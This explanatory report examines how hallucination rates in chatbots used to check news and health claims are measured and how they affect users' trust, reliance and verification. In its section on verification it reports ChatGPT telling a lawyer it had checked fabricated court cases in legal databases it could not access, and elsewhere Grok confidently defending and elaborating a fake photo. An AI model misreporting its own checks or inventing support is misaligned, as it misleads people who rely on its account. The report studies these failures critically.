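# How hallucination rates affect trust in language models used as fact-checkers in news and healthcare

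## What language models do as fact-checkers and what trust in them means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude let anyone type questions to such a model. Many people now use them to ask whether a headline is true or a piece of medical advice is sound. A model used this way is an LLM fact-checker, whether or not it also searches the web. Its answers are often right, but some contain a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the model's source does not support. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain one. The main open question is whether people rely on a checker less when it makes more errors, and whether they stop checking its answers once it rarely makes them.

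In June 2025, after President Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photos of troops asleep on a crowded floor. A user on X posted an answer from ChatGPT that placed the troops at Kabul airport during the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. The answer included a title for the photo set, the dates the photo was taken and published, and the name of a US military image archive. Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, a PolitiFact fact-check, found that the San Francisco Chronicle had first published the photos the day Newsom shared them. A search of the archive found no match. The user later accepted that the photos were not from Afghanistan, but other people on X were also accusing Newsom of reusing old photos.

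The health case caused more harm. A 60-year-old man had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to cut chloride, one of its components, from his diet. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* reports that the man consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and stayed in hospital for three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* noted that the doctors who published the case could not verify the conversation, so the exact question and answer remain unknown. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake.

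### The steps of a check

A model checks a claim in roughly five steps. It reads the claim, recalls or searches for evidence, weighs that evidence, gives a verdict (true, false or unsure) and explains it. This is a simplification, because the model writes its answer word by word and its explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. The steps still help show where an answer went wrong, since a hallucination can enter at any of them.

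Models sometimes make errors because they misread what they are given. FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning* reports that, according to the journal that published the bromide case, the suggestion to replace chloride with bromide probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. Bromide can replace chloride for that purpose, but the same statement is dangerously false as an answer to a question about food. Models can also misread images. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation that put claims to several chatbots, found that ChatGPT described an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts rather than the image files. That is a fair criticism of the test, but many users also paste links, and a model that cannot open a link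 has only the wording of the question to work from.

A model's evidence can fail in different ways depending on where it comes from. A model working from memory consults no documents. It generates text from numerical weights set during training, and that text can look like a record whether or not the record exists. The Kabul answer, with its two precise dates and named archive, looked exactly like a record. Searching the web gives the model real documents, but some are unreliable, and a model that reports one of these faithfully can still tell the user something false. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described hoax papers about an invented medical condition, which named a nonexistent university and contained a line admitting that the paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were citing the condition as real, including to users who described their symptoms.

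Even a genuine document does not settle a claim unless it is relevant. Full Fact found that Grok, the chatbot on X, had treated a lease notice from Manchester City Council as proof that preparations for a project called Number 10 North had begun before the politician Andy Burnham's election as MP for Makerfield. Grok had misjudged the relevance of a real notice that was unrelated to the claim.

The model then gives a verdict or declines to give one. In September 2026, a doctored photo circulated that appeared to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on a finger at a White House state dinner. The unaltered original, by a Getty Images photographer, was already online when Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked four chatbots about the photo. ChatGPT and Gemini called it fake, Microsoft's Copilot found too little evidence either way, and Grok called it real. When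 pressed, Grok answered that it was sure.

Grok's explanation shows that the last step also went wrong. It described Musk holding a spoon near his face and said his place matched the official seating, though a correct seat would not show that the photo was genuine. Each time Novak asked a follow-up question, Grok added more supporting detail for a scene that never took place. Asking a model for reasons prompts it to generate more text, and it can produce reasons for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one.

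### Kinds of error

The most obvious error is a wrong verdict, either accepting something fake or rejecting something real. Grok accepted a fake photo of Musk, and ChatGPT rejected genuine photos of soldiers. Rejecting true reports also does harm because it gives people a reason to disbelieve accurate news, though people tend to worry more about accepted fakes.

A model can also support a correct verdict with an invented source or reason. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, NPR (2025) showed chatbots an image that people were passing off as a scene from the war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that it was not from that conflict, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that no such reports existed. It then falsely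 claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A user who trusted that answer might come away with a new false belief, while one who checked the links and found them worthless might reject the whole answer, including the correct verdict.

An answer of "unsure" is harder to classify. It is not a hallucination, because it contains no false statement, and on some questions it is the best answer available. But it is a different kind of error when the evidence can be found, as it could for the Musk photo. Refusals are similarly hard to classify. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that a US government chatbot answered some users who asked about the 2020 presidential election and refused others. A user who is refused may well conclude that the election result is in doubt, although it is not.

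### Who asks

The harm an error does depends a good deal on who is asking. Ordinary readers ask about headlines, and Columbia Journalism Review has described people using tools like Grok to check whether images they see online are fake. Professionals also use these tools, often for narrower tasks. When a picture of President Trump with a walking frame spread in December 2025, Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, relied on Gemini to detect SynthID, a watermark that Google adds to images from its own AI tools. This is much safer than asking a chatbot whether a picture looks real, although a missing watermark is only weak evidence that an image is real, because another company's generator may have made it.

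In medicine, doctors and patients both consult chatbots. A doctor writing in The Mining Journal (2025) described using ChatGPT in the office for difficult cases, but cautioned that it can misunderstand a question. Patients get conflicting advice about using chatbots. Gounder reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has recommended AI to patients as a second opinion better informed than any doctor in the country. OpenAI's terms state that its services are not for diagnosis or treatment, as a spokesperson pointed out to Live Science for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

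### Trust, reliance and verification

To trust someone, in the everyday sense, is to take them at their word. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus points out that trusting a human speaker this way assumes the speaker is both knowledgeable and sincere. Magnus argues that neither condition fits a chatbot, because it has no beliefs in the usual sense to be sincere about. This leaves the more modest question of whether a user should believe the text in the chat window without confirming it elsewhere.

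Trust is a user's belief that the checker is right, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire or a rating. Reliance means acting on the checker's answer or changing one's judgement to match it. Verification means the user checks the answer against another source.

Trust, reliance and verification do not always move together. Suppose a chatbot tells two neighbours that a rumour about their town's tap water being unsafe is false. One has caught the chatbot in mistakes before and half expects another, but it is late and the shops are shut, so he drinks the water without checking. The other thinks the chatbot is almost certainly right but still rings the water company, because she has a baby in the house. Anyone predicting their behaviour from a questionnaire about trust would have been wrong about both.

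*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes much the same distinctions, but with skepticism in place of trust, and adds that verification may fail. A user can look for an error and miss it, or look in the wrong place. Magnus recalls two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. The lawyer probably felt that he had verified the citations, although he had only asked the same source again.

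Reliance can be a mistake or a sensible choice, depending on whether the checker happens to be right.

| | User follows the verdict | User does not follow the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker is right** | Appropriate reliance: the user ends up with a correct answer | Under-reliance: the user turns down a correct answer |
| **Checker is wrong** | Over-reliance: the user takes on the checker's error | Appropriate rejection: the user avoids the error |

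The man who ate sodium bromide relied too much on a chatbot, if his account of the conversation is accurate. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes a less dramatic case of over-reliance, in which a patient puts off seeing a doctor because of authoritative-looking advice. Under-reliance is also a mistake, as when someone goes on believing a health rumour after a chatbot has correctly debunked it, but it leads to fewer headlines and case reports.

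Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the checker is right. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, take the idea from the automation researchers Lee and See, who contrasted it with trusting a system too much or too little. Ryser and colleagues describe overtrust as excessive reliance, so their term covers both a belief and a behaviour. The difference matters because a person can hold the right belief about a checker and still use it badly.

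If a checker answers only "true" or "false" and is right about 90 claims in 100, a user who follows every verdict gets 90 correct answers and 10 cases of over-reliance. Another user knows the checker's record and follows 90% of its verdicts, but picks them blindly. On average, this user follows 81 right verdicts and 9 wrong ones, and rejects 9 right verdicts and 1 wrong one. The 81 right verdicts followed and the 1 wrong verdict rejected make 82 correct answers, 8 fewer than the first user gets. The overall rate doesn't help a user decide which verdicts to reject. To get more than 90 correct answers, a user needs some sign of which verdicts are wrong, or has to verify the claims. People can use the rate to decide when verifying is worth the effort. A one-in-ten chance of error is tolerable in an argument about a football score but far too high for a change of medication.

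Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. It is a habit of mind, whereas over-reliance is an outcome, and either can occur without the other. A user with no knowledge of chemistry who follows a wrong answer about bromide has over-relied, but had no better judgement to override. Someone would show the bias if they noticed that the face of Apple's Tim Cook, across the table in the Musk photo, was badly warped, but disregarded this because Grok's answer was confident. The bias can also stop a person from looking closely at all, because the machine has not flagged a problem. Blanchard and colleagues mention a related hypothesis, "cognitive surrender", that regular users of AI gradually hand over the monitoring of their own thinking.

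### Why fluent wording no longer helps

A user who wants to know which answers to doubt will naturally look at how they are written. This used to work reasonably well. Magnus gives the example of a reader who judges an account of high-energy physics partly by whether the author writes like a physicist. Sociologists of science distinguish command of a field's language from the ability to contribute to the field, but in people the two tend to go together, since it is hard to pick up the language of physics without learning some physics. Careful prose also took effort to write, so it was a fair sign that the writer had done the work.

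An LLM learns expert phrasing from its training text, so it can sound like an expert even when it is wrong. Asked about a viral picture of President Trump kissing an assistant on a golf course, Claude listed reasons to think it was a real photo, including the "natural depth of field falloff" and the consistent direction of the light. Novak (2026), in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, identified the image as AI-generated. A photo analyst might have used the same phrases, but only after training and a close look at the picture, and readers have learned to take such phrases as evidence of both.

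Magnus rests part of his case on a stronger claim, that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world. That claim is open to dispute, and his examples come from the ChatGPT of 2023. But the point about style requires only that a model writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones, and Blanchard and colleagues observe that correct and hallucinated responses can be equally fluent and confident. Even if a model were right 99 times in 100, its prose would not show which answer was wrong.

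It is natural to fall back on testing the chatbot on a familiar topic. This works well with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the questioner's did. Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and the answers were sometimes pretty good. He then asked about a related but obscure idea, the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and one reply wrongly said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

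## How hallucination rates and fact-checker reliability are measured

Researchers ask a model thousands of questions and count its errors, because a few questions on a familiar topic aren't enough to show how often it goes wrong. They measure its hallucination rate when it writes summaries or answers questions, and count how often it gives the wrong verdict when it judges claims that someone else wrote.

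Readers can easily confuse a hallucination rate with a fact-checking accuracy score, because a chatbot asked about a rumour both judges the claim and makes statements of its own. A test that scores only verdicts would have given full marks to the Gemini model that was right about Prince William and then invented a story about King Charles.

Measuring a checker's reliability also requires two rates, because it can accept a false claim or reject a true one. The catch rate is the share of false claims it calls false, and the false-flag rate is the share of true claims it calls false. A checker that called every claim true would have a false-flag rate of zero but would catch no false claims.

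### Summaries compared with a source

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes a well-known leaderboard of hallucination rates. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles, on subjects that include medicine, law and politics, and asks for a short summary of each. It instructs the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge. A detection model then compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and the share of such summaries is the model's hallucination rate.

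This procedure measures faithfulness to the article, which may itself be wrong. A model would pass if it accurately summarised one of the hoax papers about an invented medical condition, but fail if it added a true and useful fact from memory.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results from Vectara's leaderboard as of 22 October 2026. Hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% across the latest model from each of four laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI). Newer models did not consistently do better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 12.1%, against 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four of the newest models, at 5.6%. Hobbs and Hinson founded a company that sells a fact-checking product, so they have a reason to emphasize errors, but Vectara produced the scores.

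When Vectara introduced its current set of articles, several models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had hallucination rates above 10%, while the small, fast Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. These results do not show that models have become less truthful. One possible explanation is that models trained to reason are more likely to draw inferences, which the instructions forbid in these summaries but which are often useful in other tasks.

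Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on which articles the models summarize. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* cites a popular leaderboard on which the best models hallucinated in just under 1% of summaries of short documents. Vectara's rates rose when it replaced 1,000 older articles with its current collection, which includes much longer and more technical ones. The models had not changed, so comparing figures from before and after the switch would wrongly suggest that they had become worse.

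The measured rate also depends on the judge. Vectara has a second leaderboard that uses FaithJudge, a language model that sees examples of hallucinations marked by people. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a selection of its results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.65%, close to its 7.0% on the main leaderboard, but GPT-4.1 had 11.94%, more than twice its 5.6%. GPT-4.1 therefore did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the main leaderboard but clearly worse on the second. The two leaderboards also use different tasks, so the judge may not explain the whole reversal.

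Even with the same answers and the same judge, the hallucination rate depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. In a 2025 chart of errors on ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on, OpenAI reported both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major wrong claim. For its o3 model, 12.7% of claims were wrong, and 22.0% of responses contained a major error. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of wrong claims, at 12.9%, but a lower share of responses with a major error, at 20.6%.

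The gap between the two counts also hints at how errors are spread. An o3 response had 7.7 correct claims on average, so about nine claims in total. If wrong claims were spread randomly, roughly 70% of responses would contain at least one. The actual figure of 22% is lower partly because it leaves out minor errors, and probably also because wrong claims cluster in the same responses. The rate per response matters more to a reader who acts on a whole answer, while the rate per claim matters more to a journalist who takes one sentence from it.

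### Questions answered from memory

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the closed-book test *AA-Omniscience* at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The model answers 6,000 questions without documents or web search. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains, including health. They come from academic and industry sources, so they resemble what a professional might look up more than what a patient might type.

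On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first at its highest setting, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and answering "unsure" doesn't lower it. The model therefore got about 12% of questions wrong, and on the other 9% it declined to answer or was only partly right.

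Claude Fable 5.2 answered 12% of the questions wrong, but its hallucination rate is about 57% because Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all the answers that were not fully right (12 out of 21). By that measure it does far worse than Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate is 4%. This is a sensible way to measure how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer, but most people take "hallucination rate" to mean how likely the answer in front of them is to be wrong. Of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gave that were either fully right or wrong, about 13% were wrong.

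Because the denominator includes only the questions a model fails to get right, its hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 turned one "unsure" in every 100 questions into a right answer, its rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same 12 wrong answers would be divided by 20 questions instead of 21. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

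The published hallucination rates for a model named Gemini 4 Argon are 4% on closed-book questions and 12.1% on Vectara's summaries. Neither rate can be worked out from the other, so one kind of test is a poor substitute for another.

Closed-book scores have improved a good deal. When the test first came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on a difficult question. The leading net score is now 67, even though the current version is harder because the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

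A fact-checker's accuracy can depend on whether it has web access or works from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives figures from a Google test of models that were current in late 2025. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% of questions right from memory and 73.2% on the search tasks. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two parts used different questions, so these figures don't cleanly measure what search adds, but Claude was much closer to the other two models on the search tasks. All three scored between 39 and 46% on questions about images, far below their search scores, which is a reason for caution when asking a chatbot whether a photo is real.

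### Tests on medical questions

The general tests provide some medical hallucination rates in the strict sense. Vectara's test includes summaries of medical articles, and AA-Omniscience includes health questions that models answer from memory.

The better-known medical benchmark is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to Artificial Analysis, it consists of 5,000 health conversations that graders score against rubrics written by physicians. The conversations range from emergency referrals to global health. Answers earn marks for including what a good doctor would want in them, so the total is not a hallucination rate. For example, if a parent asks about a feverish newborn, an answer could be accurate in every sentence and still lose most of its marks because it leaves out the advice to go to hospital. Another answer could cover everything the physicians listed, lose a few marks for one invented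 dose, and finish with a high score.

A broad score like HealthBench's is reasonable because omissions can hurt patients as much as false statements do, but it can't replace an error count. Two models with the same score could differ widely in how often they state something false, and a patient is more likely to notice that an answer lacks detail than that a dose is wrong.

A newer benchmark from the company Wisedocs, MLCR-AA, tests how well models piece together information from long, fragmented medical records. It imitates the work of people who review insurance and healthcare cases. This is closer to checking claims against a document, but the intended users are professionals who have the records in front of them. None of these tests measures how often a chatbot's answer to an ordinary health question contains a dangerous error, which is what a member of the public would most like to know.

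### How "unsure" changes a score

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is a major reason why hallucinations persist. They compare models to students taking a hard exam. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing right, a guess scores *p* points on average and "unsure" scores none, so guessing gives a higher average score however small *p* is. Because developers want high scores, they end up with models that guess.

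If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, so guessing raises the score only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The net score on AA-Omniscience has a penalty of one point, so guessing raises it when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold might be high enough for a quiz. With a penalty of nine points, a model would need to be more than 90% sure, which seems closer to what people want from an answer about drug doses.

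OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test with one right answer to each question. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, compared with only 1% for the older o4-mini. This means gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on at most 48% of the questions. A ranking by accuracy gives it no credit for this, because unanswered questions count the same as wrong answers.

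Better scoring can't prevent every error, because a model can only withhold a doubtful answer if it has some internal sign that the answer is doubtful. Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise in the first stage of training, when nothing in the data allows a model to distinguish a true statement from a similar false one. Penalizing wrong answers encourages a model to express uncertainty in these cases, but doesn't supply the missing information.

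More caution does not always make a model more useful. According to Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Someone who wants ideas to follow up might well prefer Mythos 5.1. The change looks worse for fact-checking, because any heavier penalty for wrong answers would increase Mythos 5's lead.

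Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change how they score answers, because adding a hallucination test does little while the headline rankings still reward guessing. One prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall index, has made part of this change. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate another 5%.

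Other tests leave "unsure" responses out of the calculation. Vectara calculates its hallucination rate only on the articles a model summarises, so a model could improve its rate by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the 25 best models included only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

### Claims checked against a document

Tests of fact-checkers use existing claims. The best-known test, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets. Each item pairs a document with a claim, and expert annotators have labeled whether the document supports the claim. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as reproducing those labels. Language models wrote most of the claims, in summaries or in answers to questions.

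The leaderboard scores systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. It uses this measure because supported claims can far outnumber unsupported ones. In RAGTruth, the largest collection, 15,102 of the 16,371 test claims are supported, so a program that called every claim supported would be right 92% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, which is the same as random guessing.

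By mid-November 2026, the best system on the leaderboard was nimble-v4-max, which averaged 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson scored their own product, GauntletScore, at 79.51% on the same 29,320 claims. They rightly call this a tie, since the margin of error on their score runs from 78.5% to 80.5% and the top five published systems are within about a point of one another. Scores vary much more between collections than between these systems. The leading systems get around 90% on REVEAL but only about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions with answers that cite sources.

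Fact-checkers with similar averages can behave very differently. GauntletScore sends each claim to two commercial models that return a probability instead of text, and adds a larger general-purpose model when those two do not confidently agree that the claim is supported. Hobbs and Hinson, who don't name the models, compared GauntletScore with each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. The table omits one commercial model, whose results were almost the same as the other's.

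| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The commercial model tends to accept doubtful claims. The general-purpose model is stricter and wrongly rejects about one supported claim in five. Which is better depends on the work. An editor with time to check every flag might choose the strict model, but the lenient one might be better for a reader who would stop believing a flagged story.

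Automated fact-checkers can miss many errors in news summaries. One of the 11 collections compares full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of its claims are unsupported. The commercial model caught 21 of them, while GauntletScore, which examines a summary one sentence at a time, caught 33. Many of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were single wrong details in an otherwise accurate summary, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time, which a hurried reader would also miss.

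Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and asked whether 3,396 short claims about them were supported, refuted or not found in the text. The strongest models reached 97% accuracy, much higher than on LLM-AggreFact. The difference is probably due in part to how the false claims were made. Demir and Canbaz had a language model write them by set recipes, such as reversing the outcome of a case, and a deliberate reversal may be easier to spot than an accidental error.

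Even when given the whole decision, the models accepted some unsupported claims. They were better at detecting claims that the text contradicted than claims it didn't mention, and they did worst on plausible citations that the decision never made. This matters for rumours because many have no document contradicting them, since people rarely write that an event didn't happen until someone claims it did.

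A model can give the right verdict without using the evidence it was given. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A model that relied on the text should change its verdict to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. The models often kept their verdict and cited something irrelevant or nothing. In one example, a small Llama model kept accepting the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, which it had presumably learned in training.

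Some of this persistence may be legitimate, since a document can support a claim in more than one place. Answering from memory also does no harm when the remembered fact is right. But a checker that relies on memory will struggle with very recent news, and a benchmark full of well-known facts will overstate how well it reads documents.

### How far to believe a "false" verdict

A fact-checker's catch rate is the share of known false claims that it flags. A user who sees a flag needs to know something different, the chance that the flagged claim is false. Bayes' rule relates the two, but calculating that chance also requires the base rate, which is the share of all submitted claims that are false.

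Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-flag rate. Out of all the claims submitted, a share *bc* are false and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are true and flagged anyway. The chance that a flagged claim really is false is therefore

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In the same way, the chance that an accepted claim really is true is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*)).

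On the full LLM-AggreFact test, the commercial models accepted 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones. If we treat "supported" as "true", a checker with those rates that reviewed 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, would catch 67 of the false claims and miss 33. It would also flag 11% of the 900 true claims, or 99, and accept the other 801. Of its 166 "false" verdicts, 67 would be right, or about 40%. Of its 834 acceptances, 801 would be right, or about 96%.

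Now suppose that half of the 1,000 claims are false. The same checker catches 335 of them and misses 165, and it wrongly flags 55 true claims and accepts the other 445. A "false" verdict is now right about 86% of the time, and an acceptance only about 73%.

| Share of claims that are false | "False" verdicts that are right | Acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 99% |
| 10% | 40% | 96% |
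| 50% | 86% | 73% |

So whether users should doubt the checker's flags or its approvals depends on what they submit. Someone who checks every story from a reliable newspaper should be wary when the checker flags one, while someone who submits only forwarded messages that already look suspicious should be wary when it accepts one. Few users know precisely what share of their submissions is false, but most could tell which of these two people they resemble.

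Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a fact-checker. When 10% of claims are false, the checker in the example gives the right verdict on 868 out of 1,000 claims. A program that accepted every claim would get 900 right but catch none of the false ones.

A quicker method is to divide the catch rate by the false-flag rate. The resulting ratio is how many times a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false. For the checker in the example, it is 67 divided by 11, or about 6. If 10% of claims are false, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to about 6 to 9, which is again a 40% chance that the claim is false. At that base rate, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the ratio is above 9. The stricter general-purpose model has a ratio of only about 4, so its flags would be right 30% of the time, although its balanced accuracy is slightly higher.

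Even a model with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Kucharski imagines a model that scans each day's news for something that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having happened, and makes a mistake 1% of the time in either direction. Ten out of eleven of its reports would be false alarms. Kucharski took the 1% from a leaderboard of hallucinated summaries and "optimistically" assumed that it would hold for detecting events. Summarising a document and judging whether something happened are different tasks, so the actual error rate may be higher, which would increase the share of false alarms.

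*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, and put a realistic base rate of such references at about 2%. The tools wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of good references. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the bad references and flagged 5% of the good ones, so at a 2% base rate about 16% of its flags would be right. This was the best result for any tool the researchers hadn't designed. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad references but flagged 70% of the good ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. Kim and colleagues recommend that a person check each flagged reference, since a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author.

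The calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same outside the test, but they may change. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in their main set, but 76% of genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent to have been in its training data. The model tended to treat unfamiliar references as fake. A fact-checker with the same tendency would be least reliable on breaking news, when people most want to use one.

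### What a published figure has to include

Balanced accuracy alone isn't enough to tell how likely a verdict is to be right. A score of 79.5% could come from a checker that catches 67% of false claims and flags 8% of true ones, or from one that catches 90% and flags 31%. If 10% of claims are false, a flag from the first checker is right 48% of the time and a flag from the second 24%. Publishers of reliability figures should therefore report the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately, so that users can apply the base rate (the share of claims that are false) in their own material. Plain accuracy and the share of flags that were right can't be interpreted without the base rate of the test.

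The publisher also has to state how often the checker answered "unsure" and how the scoring treated those answers. Kim and colleagues built a reference checker that reached a decision on 86% of references. It caught 82% of the bad references when they counted undecided cases as acceptances, and 99% when they excluded those cases. Both figures are accurate, but an advertiser would naturally use the higher one. GauntletScore counts a claim as unsupported unless the system is fully confident in it, which raises the catch rate but also produces more false flags.

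The number of false claims in a test should also be reported, because a large test may contain few of them. The news-summary collection in LLM-AggreFact has 558 claims, but the catch rate is calculated from only the 57 unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson put GauntletScore's balanced accuracy on this collection at 76%, with a margin of error from 70 to 83%. The leaderboard does not list margins of error.

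To interpret a hallucination rate, a reader needs to know the unit (claims, responses or questions), the denominator, whether the model could search the web, and who or what judged the output. The judge's errors can affect the rate more than the model's hallucinations do. Suppose a detector catches 67% of summaries that contain hallucinations and wrongly flags 11% of those that don't. If a model hallucinates in 5 of every 100 summaries, the detector would catch about 3 of those 5 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 95, so the published rate would be nearly 14%. A model that never hallucinated would be given a rate of 11%. Vectara's detector may be much more accurate than this, but a reader needs both of its error rates to know how much of a published 6% or 12% comes from the model.

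Reported rates should include the exact wording of the prompt and the date of the test. In tests on four models, Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt alone changed a model's false-flag rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the models' ranking hardly changed. They also tested Claude Opus 4.7 twice on the same references, and it wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine ones in May 2026 and 15% in September, under the same model name.

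## Experiments that change how often the system is wrong

Few people who use a chatbot ever see a published error rate. They judge its accuracy from the answers they get, and their judgment may not follow the true rate. To find out whether it does, researchers set the error rate themselves and measure how much people rely on the system. The results suggest that people rely less on a system that makes more errors, provided they can see the errors. When nobody tells them which answers were wrong, the error rate may make no difference.

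### Bids for an AI tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used money to measure reliance. They had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind people use to plan projects. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch and a written prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, depending on the participant's randomly chosen group. A summary then showed participants the percentage of errors.

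Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool, and the others did neither. Because the bid affects whether people buy but not the price they pay, they do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

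The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both drops were statistically significant but small, given how much reliability differed. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected the tool to keep failing at the rate shown, would bid the reward multiplied by the success rate. Anthis and colleagues did not make this comparison; the last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

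| Errors shown | Mean bid | Break-even bid | Success rate at which the mean bid breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 54% |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 48% |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 42% |

Based on the error rates, the break-even bid falls by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, but the mean bid fell by only 6 cents, 30% as much. Every group bid below break-even, and the shortfall was largest for the most reliable tool. That looks like under-reliance on a good tool, whereas people usually worry about over-reliance on AI.

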